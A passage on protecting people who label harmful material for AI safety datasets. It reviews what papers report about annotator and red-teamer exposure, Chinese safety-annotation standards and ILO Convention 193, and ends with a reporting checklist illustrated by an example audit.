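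Newer papers sometimes include more detail. *ModelCitizens* reports its exempt status, the time annotators spent (about 25 to 28 minutes), their pay and the support they received. Its 828 annotators made roughly 41,000 judgements, or about 50 each if the work was spread evenly.

A paper should report the exposure of its most exposed reader as well as the average, because the average can be misleading. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, an average of 120 each. But about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The number of attempts is only a rough measure of distress, since participants could choose topics they felt comfortable with.

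Reports on guard models can omit how much harmful material each person read. The reports on WildGuard, TWGuard and DT-Guard leave this out, though they describe how people checked the labels. AI companies have discussed protections for red-teamers more directly. Pendse and colleagues cite an OpenAI document in which the company stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

### What laws and standards require

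China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* require providers who use manual labelling to write clear rules, train the labellers and spot-check the labels. A more detailed national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires a second person to review and approve every safety annotation, whereas other annotations need only a manual check of a sample from each batch.

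The standard defines safety annotations as those used to make a generative model's answers safer, so it may not cover labels that train a separate safety classifier. Tech Jacks Solutions lists it as recommended rather than mandatory, and the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce the standard's stricter measures.

Reviewing every annotation roughly doubles the number of times people read harmful material. It may also find fewer errors than you would expect from twice the reading, because reviewers see the existing label before they judge. The standard's rules for managing annotators cover training, tests and separate roles, but they don't limit exposure.

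The standard requires people to check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, to assess whether a provider has filtered its training data properly. At least 96% of each sample must be free of illegal or harmful content. This measures how much harmful content remains, not how many labels are wrong. If a sample of 4,000 passes, the people checking it could still have seen up to 160 harmful items.

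The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 to protect people who find work through digital platforms. It covers online data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The ILO's text requires governments to take appropriate measures to prevent injuries to these workers' health. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) notes that the convention binds a country only after it ratifies it. The convention probably doesn't cover researchers who label their own data or a company's direct employees, because they don't work through a platform.

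Neither the Chinese standard nor the convention caps the number of harmful items one person may read. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends daily limits, a clear way to opt out, mental health resources and sharing difficult tasks across a team. For now, such limits mostly depend on the people who run the project.

### What to report

A dataset paper should state the following, illustrated here with the example audit:

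- **Items read:** 600 of 100,000.
- **Readers:** two trained annotators, with a third person for disputed items.
- **Selection:** random within each stratum, with 209 items labelled harmful and 391 labelled safe.
- **Blinding:** readers did not see the model's labels.
- **Errors by stratum:** 21 of the 189 "harmful" labels checked and 8 of the 387 "safe" labels checked.
- **Skips:** 20 "harmful" and 4 "safe" items, which put the estimated error rate between 3.6% and 6.4% before sampling error.
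- **Exposure per person:** up to 196 harmful items over four days, plus the number that the adjudicator read.
- **Protections:** a specific warning, a cap of 50 harmful items a day, full pay for anyone who opted out, and access to a counsellor.
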